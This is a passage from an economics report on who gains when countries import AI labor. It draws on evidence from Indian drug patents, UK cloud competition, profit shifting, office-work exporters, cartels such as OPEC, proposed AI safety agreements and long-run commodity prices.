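The estimate for all four drugs is imprecise. The buyers' loss of 17.81 billion has a standard error of 12.70 billion, so the data can't rule out a loss of zero. The loss from removing ciprofloxacin alone is estimated much more precisely, with a standard error of 1.46 billion. In that case India loses about 22 times what the foreign companies gain, an even higher ratio than for all four drugs.

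### Why buyers can lose more than sellers gain

In the earlier example with tasks of different value, raising the price from 10 to 55 costs buyers about 3,040 and earns a monopolist 2,025. Buyers lose 1.5 times what the monopolist gains because they give up some worthwhile tasks. This effect alone is too small to explain the Indian result unless demand has a very different shape.

Most of the buyers' loss in India came from losing the Indian products themselves. Chaudhuri and colleagues think the main reason was access, because Indian companies supplied many more pharmacies than foreign ones did. Suppose only a third of the buyers in the task example can reach the foreign seller. At a price of 55, it sells 15 tasks and earns 675. Compared with having a local product at 10, buyers now lose about 3,710, which is 5.5 times the seller's gain.

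This part of the loss could shrink if foreign companies expanded their distribution or licensed Indian firms to sell for them. Even if it disappeared, buyers would still lose 6.46 billion rupees a year from higher prices. Holding prices down would avoid that second loss but give foreign companies less reason to expand.

Buyers lose much more when close substitutes disappear together than the sum of what they lose when each disappears alone. The separate losses from removing each of the four Indian products add up to 7.65 billion rupees. Removing all four at once costs buyers 17.81 billion, because they can't switch from one Indian drug to another. The same could apply to open-weight models. If one Chinese developer stopped releasing its models, buyers could switch to another's, but a ban on all Chinese models would remove those close substitutes too.

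### What happened after India introduced patents

Drug prices in India barely rose after patents were granted. Duggan, Garthwaite and Goyal (2016), in *The Market Impacts of Pharmaceutical Product Patents in Developing Countries*, followed about 1,000 drugs from 2003 to 2011, roughly a third of which received an Indian patent. They compared price changes after a patent grant with those for drugs that had no patent at the time. A patent raised the average price by about 3 percent in the full sample and 6 percent among newer drugs, far below the increases of 100 to 400 percent in the simulation.

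The two results are compatible because the Indian copies mostly stayed on the market. The law let companies that already made a newly patented drug continue if they paid a reasonable royalty. Drugs that received patents had an average of 14.6 sellers in early 2006 and 14.7 in early 2011. The government could also control prices or force a patent holder to license its drug, and the threat alone may have restrained prices. Where only one company sold a drug when the law took effect, a patent raised its price by about 20 percent.

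Future drugs may be more like those with one seller, since a new drug can be under patent before anyone has copied it. Low prices also had a drawback. Duggan and colleagues found little evidence that new drugs reached India faster after the reform, which they attribute to the patents adding little to expected profits.

### How far medicines resemble AI

An open-weight model limits prices much as an Indian copy of an antibiotic does. But the copied antibiotic contains the same drug as the original, while an open-weight model may do worse work than the best closed one. Other firms can't copy a frontier model whose parameters the developer keeps secret. However, a government can't easily remove an open-weight model once companies have downloaded it.

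Access would probably be less of a problem with AI. A customer in a small Indian town can use a foreign model over the internet on the day of its release, but may have to wait for a local pharmacy to stock a new drug. AI buyers can also go back to human workers, at least while enough people have the skills, whereas a patient with a serious infection may have no good alternative. Both differences suggest that an AI importer would lose less per dollar of foreign profit than the Indian simulation implies.

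A patent lasts 20 years and an antibiotic may remain useful for that whole time, but rivals can match an AI model within months. High AI prices would therefore last only if the same developers kept their lead from one model to the next.

### Cloud computing in the United Kingdom

Cloud computing is the closest existing service to AI labor, since customers also buy it remotely and pay for what they use. British customers spent £10.5 billion on it in 2024.

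The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area, while Google had 5 to 10 percent. Even at the bottom of those ranges, the market's Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is above the threshold US agencies use for "highly concentrated."

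Fewer than 1 percent of cloud customers change provider in a year. This figure alone doesn't prove that they are trapped, since satisfied customers stay too, but the CMA also found obstacles to switching, including fees for moving data out, services that work differently on each cloud, and staff who know only one provider's system. Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, which is strong evidence of rent. Both companies are American, so most of the rent probably left the UK.

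As an illustration, the CMA calculated that prices 5 percent above a competitive level would cost British customers about £500 million a year. It did not estimate how much customers were actually overpaying. Prices had risen for some services and fallen for others.

The regulator's attention brought some concessions. In March, both companies agreed to drop data fees for customers who switch and to connect their data centers directly to those of rivals, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* that they had done so by October, starting with links to Google. The CMA still wants it to be easier to manage user accounts and run applications across different clouds. It also expects AI coding agents to reduce the work of switching, so AI may weaken customers' lock-in to the companies that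 host it.

Switching between AI models should usually be easier than switching clouds, since a company can leave its stored data where it is, but this doesn't apply to AI that comes as part of other software. The CMA found that Microsoft charged Amazon and Google more for some of its software than it charged customers of its own cloud, which made the rival clouds more expensive to use. A developer that sells both a model and finished services could put customers that compete with those services at a similar disadvantage.

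Microsoft's office software may give it an advantage in AI. In October the CMA proposed applying its strictest digital rules to this software, and Stanciuc reports that the regulator wants to check whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of February 13, 2027 for a final ruling. If office workers mostly use whatever AI is already in their software, prices could stay high even if many good models are available.

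### Where the profits are taxed

A developer can sell to foreign customers through a subsidiary in a low-tax country. The subsidiary pays the parent company for the right to use the model, and the size of that payment determines how much profit each company reports. Tax law requires the two to charge each other what unrelated companies would, but a frontier model has few comparable sales to check the price against.

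In the bookkeeping example, the developer charged 55 for a task and kept 25 as rent after paying for computing and training. If all 25 is reported as profit in the United States, the 21 percent federal corporate tax brings in 5.25. If 15 of the 25 is reported in a country that charges 15 percent, the US treasury gets 2.10, less than 4 percent of the export's price, and the other country gets 2.25. These figures ignore any further US tax on foreign profits.

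Profit shifting of this kind is common. In *The Missing Profits of Nations*, the economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman found that foreign-owned firms in tax havens reported far more profit per dollar of wages than local firms did. They treated most of the excess as profit shifted from elsewhere, and estimated that multinationals moved 36 percent of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens in 2015. Wier and Zucman later estimated that the share was 37 percent in 2019, or nearly $1 trillion.

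Other economists think the problem is smaller. Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson argue that commonly used US data count some profits more than once, both at the subsidiary that earns them and at the company that owns it. Since 2018, the United States has also taxed some export income from assets such as software at a reduced rate. This gives developers a reason to keep profits at home, but the treasury collects less on them.

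The leading developers have had little profit to shift so far, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both losing money in the third quarter of 2026. Companies can usually set past losses against later profits, so both developers may owe little corporate tax for some time after they become profitable. For now, the US Treasury probably collects more from the developers' employees and from profitable suppliers such as Nvidia than from the developers themselves.

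A developer's foreign business can be much larger than its recorded exports. *AI meets trade* cites an estimate that services sold through local subsidiaries are worth nearly twice the recorded value of services sold directly across borders. Yet the tax the developer's home country collects can be much smaller than either its foreign sales or its recorded exports would suggest. The buying country usually collects little of the developer's profit too, which is one reason some governments have introduced digital services taxes.

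### Countries that export office work

India and the Philippines export work that AI labor could replace. Nasscom, India's technology industry association, estimated the industry's exports at about $224 billion in the year to March 2025, or roughly 6 percent of national output. The Philippine industry earned about $38 billion in 2024, about 8 percent of output, and employed around 1.8 million people, many of them in call centers.

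The OECD model projects some of its largest gains for India, at 0.4 to 1 point a year depending on the scenario, if Indian firms adopt AI quickly. Nearly 30 percent of India's exports come from the five sectors most exposed to AI, so fast adoption would help them compete. But the model leaves out what may be the greatest danger to India's exports, which is that foreign companies could use AI to bring customer service and similar work back home.

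Suppose a London accounting firm pays an Indian company 40 for bookkeeping that would cost 100 in London. If AI labor costs 55, the London firm will keep its Indian supplier. Indian workers then limit what AI exporters can charge, just as an open-weight model with an effective cost of 40 would. If competition brings the price of AI down to 20, the London firm gains, but the Indian company must use AI itself or lose the contract. Cheap AI therefore helps countries that buy office work but can hurt those that sell it.

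The next table assumes that AI costs 20 for a whole task and that competition forces the Indian company to pass on all its savings. The company originally sold 100 tasks, so India earned 4,000.

| Share of each task done by AI | Price to the client | Paid for foreign AI | Income left in India | Tasks needed to earn 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| One quarter | 35 | 5 | 30 | 133 |
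| Three quarters | 25 | 15 | 10 | 400 |

If AI does three quarters of each task and the lower price doubles sales to 200 tasks, India's recorded exports rise from 4,000 to 5,000. But 3,000 of that pays for foreign AI, so the income left in India falls by half, to 2,000. If Indian firms also buy 50 tasks' worth of AI for local clients, another 1,000 goes abroad, leaving 1,000 to spend on other imports, down from 4,000. Displaced workers may produce something else of value, but unless they can export it or replace imports with it, the country will still be short of foreign currency.

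Growing exports are therefore weak evidence that a country is coping well. Job growth is more reassuring, and Nasscom expected the Indian industry to add about 126,000 jobs in the year to March 2025, which suggests that people were still doing most of the work. In July 2025, however, Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, said it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2 percent of its staff. Its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch and denied that AI's productivity gains were the cause. Both figures date from before AI agents could reliably carry out long tasks on their own.

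Indian and Philippine companies could also win new kinds of work. If reorganizing a business around AI is as hard as Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue, clients will need help with it, and companies that already run their back offices are well placed to provide it. AI can also help companies sell in markets where language used to be a barrier. *AI meets trade* cites evidence that machine translation increased trade in one setting, and a call center in Manila could use such translation to serve customers in Japan or Germany. How much this adds to national income depends on how each fee is divided between people in Manila and the AI supplier.

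## When sellers can agree to hold prices up

In the examples so far, sellers act independently. Three developers that compete as in Cournot's model charge 32.5 for a task that costs 10, and buyers keep 56 percent of the surplus. If the three agreed to act as one seller, they would charge 55 and buyers would keep 25 percent. Economists call this collusion. It can be explicit, as in a cartel, or tacit, when sellers avoid undercutting each other without discussing it.

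### Why a seller would keep to the agreement

Suppose three identical developers agree to charge 55 and split the monopoly profit of 2,025, so each earns 675 per period. One of them could cut its price to 54, win every customer and earn 2,024. If the others then cut their prices to cost from the next period on, no developer earns a profit again, and the cheater has given up 675 in every later period for one period of higher profit.

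The choice depends on δ, the weight a seller puts on next period's profit. If δ is 0.9, a profit of 100 next period is worth 90 now. With *n* sellers and a monopoly profit of Π per period, keeping to the agreement is worth

(Π/*n*) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π/(*n* × (1 − δ)).

Cheating is worth almost Π. The agreement can last if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which means

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

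| Sellers | Each seller's profit per period | δ needed if sellers set prices | δ needed if sellers choose quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,013 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 675 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 405 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 203 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Collusion is harder with more sellers because each gets a smaller share of the profit, while the gain from cheating stays about the same. The last column assumes Cournot competition, where a cheater can't take the whole market. With three sellers, a cheater earns 900 in the period when it cheats and 506 in each later period.

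A period here is the time rivals need to notice a price cut and respond. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, a response time of one week gives a δ of about 0.998, high enough for 500 price-setting sellers to collude. If a response takes a year, δ is about 0.9 and at most ten sellers can collude. If there is also a 30 percent chance each year that an outsider's better model will wipe out the group's profits, δ falls to about 0.63, which is too low for even three sellers to collude. The number of sellers can therefore matter less than how quickly they see each other's prices and how secure their profits are.

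Sellers often can't see each other's prices, so a seller that loses customers may not know whether a rival cheated or demand fell. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) describes this uncertainty as the main reason economic theory gives for unstable cartels. Even when sellers meet the condition, collusion is only possible, and they may still compete.

### What oil shows about the cost of market power

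OPEC, an organization of oil-exporting states founded in 1960, is the best-known attempt to hold up the price of a widely imported good. In 2012 its members earned about $1 trillion in net revenue, according to press figures cited in *Competition in Global Oil Markets* (2014).

When low-cost producers hold back oil, more expensive fields meet some of the demand. Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, in *(Mis)Allocation, Market Power, and Global Oil Extraction* (2019), measured this waste with cost data on 13,248 oil fields from 1970 to 2014. Oil from Saudi Arabia's largest field cost about $3 a barrel to extract, compared with $12 offshore in Norway and $24 from shale in North Dakota. They calculated the cheapest way to produce the same total output and found that actual production cost $744 billion more. They attribute 14 to 22 percent of this excess to market power. An earlier version of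 the paper, *Market Power, Production (Mis)Allocation and OPEC* (2017), gives that portion as $105 to $163 billion. Taxes, wars and politics probably account for much of the rest.

This method leaves out oil that buyers would have bought at a lower price. *The Economic Cost of OPEC's Control of Global Oil*, Asker's undated summary of later work, puts OPEC's total economic cost from 1970 to 2014 at $5.7 trillion. About 85 percent of that comes from sales that never happened because the price was too high.

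The $5.7 trillion figure is hard to reconcile with another paper from the same group. *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right* (Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues, 2024) estimates that market power in oil avoided $4.1 trillion of climate damage between 1970 and 2021 by reducing consumption. It describes this benefit as substantially larger than the other welfare losses, so those losses must be below $4.1 trillion. Both works cite the same unfinished paper for the losses, so these loss figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

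Importers probably lost more than the world as a whole, because the extra money they paid for oil was a gain to exporters. In the 2024 model, a barrel in 1980 would have cost $11.10 in a competitive market instead of the actual $94.90. At those prices, a country that imported 100 million barrels paid $8.4 billion extra. But the competitive scenario also removes other distortions, such as some taxes and subsidies, so OPEC isn't responsible for the whole gap. Asker and colleagues did not estimate consumers' losses or how much money moved from importing to exporting countries.

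Some researchers doubt that OPEC is a cartel. *Emperor Has No Clothes* reports four tests of whether OPEC reduces its members' oil production. OPEC membership was not significantly associated with lower output after controlling for other factors. The article makes no claim about whether OPEC could restrict supply if it tried.

A failure to find collusion in oil is weak evidence that there was none, since the usual statistical tests have trouble telling collusion from competition in that market. A different test, based on production, found strong evidence of cooperation. Saudi Arabia could also raise the price by itself. Like a Cournot seller, a large, low-cost producer has reason to hold back output even without an agreement. The cost estimates are therefore better evidence of how market power affects a world market than of how well an agreement among exporters works.

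### How long private cartels last

Courts and regulators have often proved that private cartels agreed to hold prices up. Levenstein and Suslow studied 81 international cartels that US or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven. The average cartel had 7.4 members, and the four largest firms in its industry typically had about 75 percent of the market.

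Antitrust action ended nearly 80 percent of these cartels. About a sixth broke up earlier because members cheated or outsiders took too many sales. The vitamin B6 cartel ended after Chinese producers raised their share of the world market from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993.

Even when authorities end a cartel, the underlying cause can be economic. The first member to confess can often avoid punishment, so a member has reason to confess when collusion is no longer profitable. The French company Rhône-Poulenc told European regulators about its cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive. That cartel had little effect on prices because a large producer refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc didn't mention its more successful cartel in another chemical, and regulators later fined it for that one.

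The cartels that lasted did more than threaten cheaters. About 80 percent exchanged data on sales, production or prices, and a similar share divided up customers or territories. A third had rules for compensating members that sold less than planned. In the vitamin A cartel, a company that finished the year well over its quota had to buy vitamins from the others. These schemes made cartels less likely to break up, while cartels that actually punished members were more likely to do so.

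Patience also mattered, as the condition for δ predicts. Cartels were less stable when a member was close to bankruptcy. Market interest rates had no clear effect in this sample, but *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow 2015), a study of more than 500 US cases, found that cartels broke up more often when real interest rates were high.

These samples include only cartels that authorities caught. *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* reports that, by most published estimates, authorities uncover between 10 and 33 percent of cartels. Very short cartels may leave no trace, and very successful ones may never come to light.

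### How much importing countries pay

In *Contemporary International Cartels and Developing Countries*, Levenstein and Suslow (2004) matched cartels from the 1990s with trade data. In 1997 developing countries imported $51.1 billion of goods, or 3.7 percent of their imports, from 19 industries that had a cartel at some point in the decade. Adding industries with less precise data raises the total to $114.7 billion, which is an upper bound because the categories include many unrelated products.

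Some of these cartels had ended by 1997, and others were active only briefly. If we count only the years when each cartel was active, the affected imports in the 19 industries averaged $18.5 billion a year. Buyers lost only the part of that sum that they would not have paid without the cartels. The data exclude services, so a similar study today would miss most AI labor.

Estimates of the overcharge, the increase over the price without a cartel, vary widely. The economist John Connor's *Cartel overcharges* collects 2,041 estimates from more than 700 studies and court decisions. The median is 23 percent, but the mean is at least 49 percent because some cartels raised prices enormously. The median for international cartels was 38 percent higher than for domestic ones. A 2024 edition puts the overall median at 25 percent, according to Compass Lexecon's *On the plausibility of small cartel overcharges*.

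The dispute is about how comparable the estimates are. They come from different sources and methods, and some of the methods may overstate the effect. A statistical reanalysis that adjusts for these problems gives a mean and median overcharge of about 16 percent. Compass Lexecon, a consultancy, also argues that a cartel may choose a small overcharge to reduce the risk of detection and profit for longer.

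If all $18.5 billion of imports carried an overcharge, developing countries paid about $3.5 billion a year extra at an overcharge rate of 23 percent, or $2.6 billion at 16 percent. Firms outside the cartel supplied some of these goods and may have charged less than it did, though such firms often raise their prices when a cartel does.

Both figures are far below the 69 percent overcharge that a perfect cartel would impose in the AI example by charging the monopoly price of 55. An overcharge of 16 percent would raise the price from 32.5 to about 38 and reduce buyers' share of the surplus from 56 to 48 percent. An overcharge of 23 percent would raise the price to 40 and reduce their share to 44 percent. If AI developers colluded about as successfully as past cartels, importing economies would lose a noticeable part of their gains but keep most of them.

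### Agreements aimed only at foreign buyers

National competition laws mainly protect buyers at home, so US exporters that jointly raise prices only abroad may not break US law. The countries paying the higher prices may lack the evidence or power to punish them. Brazil, South Korea and Mexico took action against some 1990s cartels, but Levenstein and Suslow found that such cases were rare in developing countries.

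US courts give foreign buyers only limited help against cartels. In *Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran*, a 2004 case about the vitamins cartel, the Supreme Court ruled that foreign buyers could not sue under US antitrust law when their losses were independent of the cartel's effects in the United States.

The Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918 exempts some US export associations from antitrust law, as long as they don't restrain trade within the United States or harm competing US exporters. But it defines export trade as trade in "goods, wares, or merchandise," which excludes services, so it almost certainly wouldn't cover AI labor sold through remote access.

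A later law, the Export Trading Company Act of 1982, does cover services, and its definition explicitly includes "data-based services." Under the act, the Commerce Department can issue a certificate that protects exporters from criminal prosecution and triple damages for the activities listed in the certificate. To get one, exporters must show that their plan would not substantially reduce competition or unreasonably raise prices in the United States. The same legislation limits how far US antitrust law applies to export trade in general, so some agreements may be legal without a certificate.

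AI developers that charge the same list prices everywhere would find it hard to use these exemptions. An agreement to raise a worldwide price would also raise it for Americans, so US law would apply. Foreign buyers would then benefit from enforcement meant to protect Americans. To stay within the exemptions, developers would have to charge more abroad than at home and prevent foreign customers from buying through American resellers.

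Chinese exporters have some legal protection too. China's antimonopoly law allows certain agreements that protect the country's legitimate interests in foreign trade. Chinese competition had helped to end the vitamin B6 cartel, but Chinese vitamin C makers later fixed export prices themselves. When American buyers sued, the companies argued that Chinese law had required them to coordinate. A jury sided with the buyers in 2013, and the court ordered the companies to pay about $147 million after tripling the damages and deducting settlements. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2021 out of deference to China's legal system.

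### Whether frontier developers could collude

No court or competition authority is known to have found that frontier developers fixed prices. Their recent pricing looks competitive, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both cut prices on new models. A secret agreement could still exist, since most cartels may go undetected and the typical convicted one ran for years, but the price cuts suggest that any such agreement has been ineffective.

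Two features of the industry favor collusion. A few developers have most of the business from large American companies, and they publish list prices, so rivals can see a price cut within hours. Under the condition for δ, such quick detection alone would let three sellers collude easily.

Ownership links could also weaken competition, even without an agreement. Google competes with Anthropic but also owns part of it. If Google undercuts Anthropic, some of the profit it takes from Anthropic would have reached Google anyway.

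However, list prices don't show what large customers pay, because those customers negotiate private discounts. A developer can also compete without changing its price, by releasing a better model or raising subscribers' usage limits. A cartel would therefore need to agree on model quality, usage limits and release dates as well as prices. Developers with different strengths and costs would probably disagree about how to divide the market, and the disagreement would resume with each new model.

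Frequent new releases also make developers less patient. A company that expects to have the best model for only six months has little reason to protect profits two years away. Fast growth makes sellers more patient because it raises future profits, but only if they expect to keep their share of the market. OpenAI's heavy losses might also make it impatient for revenue, though investors have covered them so far.

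Open-weight models limit what a cartel could gain. If an open-weight model can do the work at an effective cost of 30, three Cournot developers already charge 30, and an agreement among them would not raise the price. If they were instead competing on price and charging 10, an agreement could raise the price to 30 but no higher. To charge more than 30, they would also need the open-weight developers to join, and even those developers couldn't take back models that customers had already downloaded. A cartel would have more power over the hardest tasks, where no open-weight model is good enough.

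Collusion among memory chip suppliers has a clearer precedent. In 2005 Samsung and Hynix, now SK Hynix, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing the price of DRAM, a common type of computer memory. Micron cooperated with the investigation in return for leniency. These three companies now make all of the high-bandwidth memory, a type of DRAM, for AI chips.

Levenstein and Suslow recount that during the earlier cartel, Michael Dell said his computer company would look for more suppliers. Buyers of high-bandwidth memory have no other suppliers to turn to. The current shortage is enough to explain high memory prices without collusion, but it would also make any collusion harder to detect.

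### Agreements made for safety

Developers may also have reasons other than price to cooperate. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

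They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity results and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push developers toward reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.

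Kaplan's objections matter for prices as well as safety. If developers can stay within the limit and still make their models better at paid work, they will keep competing on quality. The agreement will then have little effect on the market, and it may not make anyone safer either. Like a cartel, a safety agreement can break down because each member may gain by secretly breaking it while the others comply.

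An effective limit on capability could lower prices. Suppose the leading developer charges 25 because its closest rival's errors cost buyers 15 per task. If the limit stops the leader from improving and the rival catches up, price competition can push the price down to 10. Open-weight models might catch up too. The limit wouldn't restrict the quantity of AI labor, so developers could still sell as much of the permitted work as customers wanted.

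A limit could lower or raise fixed costs. In the earlier example, each developer had to spend 500 on training and the market could support three. If a limit reduced that spending to 300, a fourth could enter and the Cournot price would fall from 32.5 to 28. But if proving that safeguards work added 100 to the original 500, the market could support only two developers and the price would rise to 40. Expensive safety tests therefore help large incumbents most when smaller developers must pay the same amount.

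Prices would be more likely to rise if the agreement limited computing power or sales instead of capability. Three Cournot developers supply 67.5 tasks in total. An agreement that left them enough computing power for only 45 would raise the price to the monopoly level of 55, even if nobody intended this. Rules that kept out new developers or banned open-weight models could also raise prices by removing the buyer's alternatives.

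A capability limit could also make secret price-fixing easier. Progress would be slower and models more similar, so developers would have less to disagree about and more reason to value future profits. If the yearly chance of losing those profits to an outsider fell from 30 to 10 percent, δ in the earlier example would rise from about 0.63 to 0.81. That would be high enough for five price-setting sellers to collude when rivals take a year to respond.

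Even if prices didn't rise, the limit would delay better models, and buyers would lose their benefits, mainly on the hardest tasks. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how much harm the limit prevents. Oil is only partly comparable. High oil prices reduced consumption, which produced the climate benefits that Asker and colleagues estimate. But if the danger in AI comes from a few very capable systems, raising the price of AI for ordinary bookkeeping would do little to reduce it.

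How developers check each other's compliance with AI limits also affects the risk of collusion. Members of a European cardboard cartel sent data on orders, production and capacity to Fides, a Swiss company. The supposedly anonymous totals it returned helped them monitor their agreement. An outside body that verified AI limits could avoid helping developers collude in this way by testing models and reporting only whether they passed. It would not need to share any developer's prices, customers or plans for new computing capacity.

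## Who gains when AI becomes cheaper to run, and what commodity prices show

The examples so far have kept the cost of a task at 10, but computing gets cheaper every year. How much of the saving reaches buyers depends on pass-through, the share of a change in the seller's cost that shows up in the price. Suppose better chips and software lower the cost of a task from 10 to 0, while demand remains *P* = 100 − *Q*. With *n* Cournot sellers and a cost of *c*, the price is

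*P* = (100 + *n* × *c*)/(*n* + 1).

When the cost falls, *n* sellers therefore pass on *n*/(*n* + 1) of the saving through a lower price. A monopolist passes on half, and three sellers pass on three quarters.

| Sellers | Price when a task costs 10 | Price when it costs 0 | Buyers' gain | Sellers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 10 | 0 | 950 | 0 |
| Three (Cournot) | 32.5 | 25 | 534 | 356 |
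| One | 55 | 50 | 238 | 475 |
| One, with a substitute at 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 700 |

In the last row, the seller charges just under 30 both before and after, because its own cost did not limit its price. Buyers pay the same, but their share of the possible surplus falls from 60 to 49 percent.

The price in that row falls only when the substitute gets cheaper. For the open-weight model in the earlier example, free computing removes the running cost of 5 but leaves the 25 for checking and correction, so the frontier developer must lower its price to 25. If the best substitute is a human worker, cheaper computing doesn't lower the ceiling on the developer's price unless wages fall.

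Chip suppliers can also keep part of the saving. If a single supplier sells computing to three developers and its cost falls from 10 to 0, it cuts its price from 55 to 50. The developers then cut theirs from 66.25 to 62.5, so buyers get 3.75 of the 10 saved.

These results assume straight-line demand. With some other demand curves, a monopolist can pass on more than it saves. If a 1 percent price increase always cut purchases by 2 percent, a monopolist would charge twice its cost, so a fall in cost from 10 to 5 would lower the price from 20 to 10. Under Levy Yeyati's bargaining rule, pass-through is 1 minus the supplier's share of the surplus, so a supplier that gets half passes on half of any saving.

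### Prebisch and Singer on who keeps productivity gains

In 1950 Raúl Prebisch and Hans Singer, two economists at the United Nations, argued that food and raw materials had become cheaper relative to manufactured goods. Nineteenth-century economists had expected the opposite, because factories kept improving while farmers had to turn to poorer land. They thought countries that exported commodities would therefore share in industrial progress without building factories.

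*The Economic Development of Latin America and its principal problems* (Prebisch, 1950) used British trade prices to show that a given quantity of commodities bought about 36 percent fewer manufactures in 1936–38 than in 1876–80. *The Origins and Interpretation of the Prebisch-Singer Thesis* (Toye and Toye, 2012) traces these figures to an anonymous UN study that Singer wrote.

In Prebisch's example, output per worker rises by 20 percent in commodities and 60 percent in industry, and the two contribute equally to a finished product. If prices fall in line with costs, both groups can buy 40 percent more finished goods. If instead industrial incomes rise by 80 percent and commodity producers' incomes by 20 percent, prices don't fall, and industrial producers can buy 68 percent more while commodity producers can buy only 12 percent more.

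Prebisch thought the business cycle caused the difference. Industrial workers won higher wages in booms and resisted cuts when a slump followed. Workers on farms and in mines were rarely organized, so their incomes fell further in slumps. Toye and Toye describe Singer's explanation as relying less on cycles. He argued that technical progress in manufacturing raised producers' incomes, while progress in commodities lowered prices for consumers. Industrial countries gained both ways, since they made the manufactures and bought the commodities. Singer later stressed that he had questioned only how the two sides would divide the gains from trade, not whether both were likely to gain.

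A country that imports AI labor could be in the same position as the commodity exporters. Suppose it buys tasks from a monopolist at 55 and pays by selling shirts at 5, so a task costs 11 shirts. The monopolist's cost then falls to 0, and it lowers its price to 50. AI also cuts the cost of making shirts by a fifth, and competition forces shirtmakers to lower their price to 4. A task now costs 12.5 shirts, but making 12.5 shirts costs the same as making 10 did before, so the country is still slightly better off. Worse terms of trade show that an exporter has given away part of its productivity gain, but it may have kept the rest.

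### What the long-run price data show

Commodity prices have often fallen, but far from always. In *The Prebisch-Singer Hypothesis*, Harvey, Kellard and colleagues (2010) tested the relative prices of 25 commodities, using data that begin in the seventeenth century, and found a significant downward trend in eleven of them over all or part of the period. In later work with a single index of commodity prices, Harvey and colleagues found a downward trend with breaks over the whole industrial age, and a faster decline since the 1870s.

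The result depends on the choice of commodities and years. In *From boom to bust*, Jacks tracks 42 commodities and estimates that their real prices, weighted by the value of production in 1975, rose 47 percent between 1950 and 2023. Crops have tended to become cheaper over the long run, while oil and other energy products have become more expensive. Jacks also adjusts prices for inflation, whereas Prebisch compared commodity prices with the prices of manufactures.

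Manufactured goods also improve, and price indexes may miss this. If a tractor costs twice as much but does twice the work, the farmer who buys it has lost nothing. Prebisch regretted that his data ignored quality. Lipsey (1994), in *Quality Change and other Influences on Measures of Export Prices*, estimated that the UN's index of manufactured export prices probably overstated their long-run rise by 1 percent a year or more. That could be enough to erase the whole trend against commodities, which a study cited by Toye and Toye put at only about 1 percent a year over the four decades after the Second World War. Lipsey nevertheless concluded that no plausible correction would reverse the fall in relative commodity prices in the 1980s.

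Another objection is that British import prices included freight, which became cheaper in the late nineteenth century, so Britain could have paid less for wheat even if the farmer abroad received as much as before. *From the Classical to Empiricists* (Chakraborty and Sarkar, 2019) reports Sarkar's reply. If cheaper freight had caused the fall in commodity prices, freight rates and commodity prices should have moved together, but they did not in any of his regressions. Prices recorded at the ports where the goods were loaded would be stronger evidence than this indirect test.

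Britain's history suggests that competition matters more than the type of product. In the first half of the nineteenth century, its export prices fell relative to its import prices. Chakraborty and Sarkar attribute this to cotton textiles, whose makers cut costs quickly but faced competition from local weavers abroad and from wool. Foreign customers got much of the benefit. Later British exports came from industries with a few large firms and little local competition, and those firms could keep more of their savings.

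Manufacturing hasn't always protected poorer exporters either. In *The Manufactures Terms of Trade and Global Value Chains*, Parra-Lancourt finds that developing countries' manufactures have lost about half their value relative to those of developed countries since 1980. Parra-Lancourt suggests that this is due to unequal market power, since large firms in rich countries often lead the supply chains. But the changing mix of products could also explain some of the fall.

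On this evidence, AI exporters would keep most of their productivity gains only if they faced little competition. So far they look more like the cotton manufacturers, because the price of AI work of a fixed difficulty has fallen rapidly. Lipsey's point about quality also applies, since a buyer who gets a better model for the same price has received part of the gain.

### When an exporter produces more and becomes poorer

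An exporter can pass on so much of its progress that it ends up worse off than if it had made none. Bhagwati (1958), in *Immiserizing Growth*, worked out when this happens in a model with two countries, two goods and full employment. In slightly simplified notation, growth makes the exporting country poorer if

(*C*/*M*) × ε + (*Y*/*M*) × σ + γ < 1 − η.

*M* is how much of the good the country imports, *C* is how much it consumes in total and *Y* is how much it produces. ε measures how strongly its consumers respond to the good's price, and σ measures how strongly its producers respond. γ measures how much growth adds to its production of the good at unchanged prices, and η measures how strongly foreign buyers respond to the price of its exports.

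The terms with ε and σ can't be negative, so the condition can hold only if η is below 1 or γ is below zero. If η is below 1, a 1 percent price cut raises foreign purchases by less than 1 percent, so the exporter sells more but earns less. If γ is negative, growth in the export industry draws workers and capital away from industries that compete with imports. An AI boom could do this by bidding up engineers' wages and the price of electricity.

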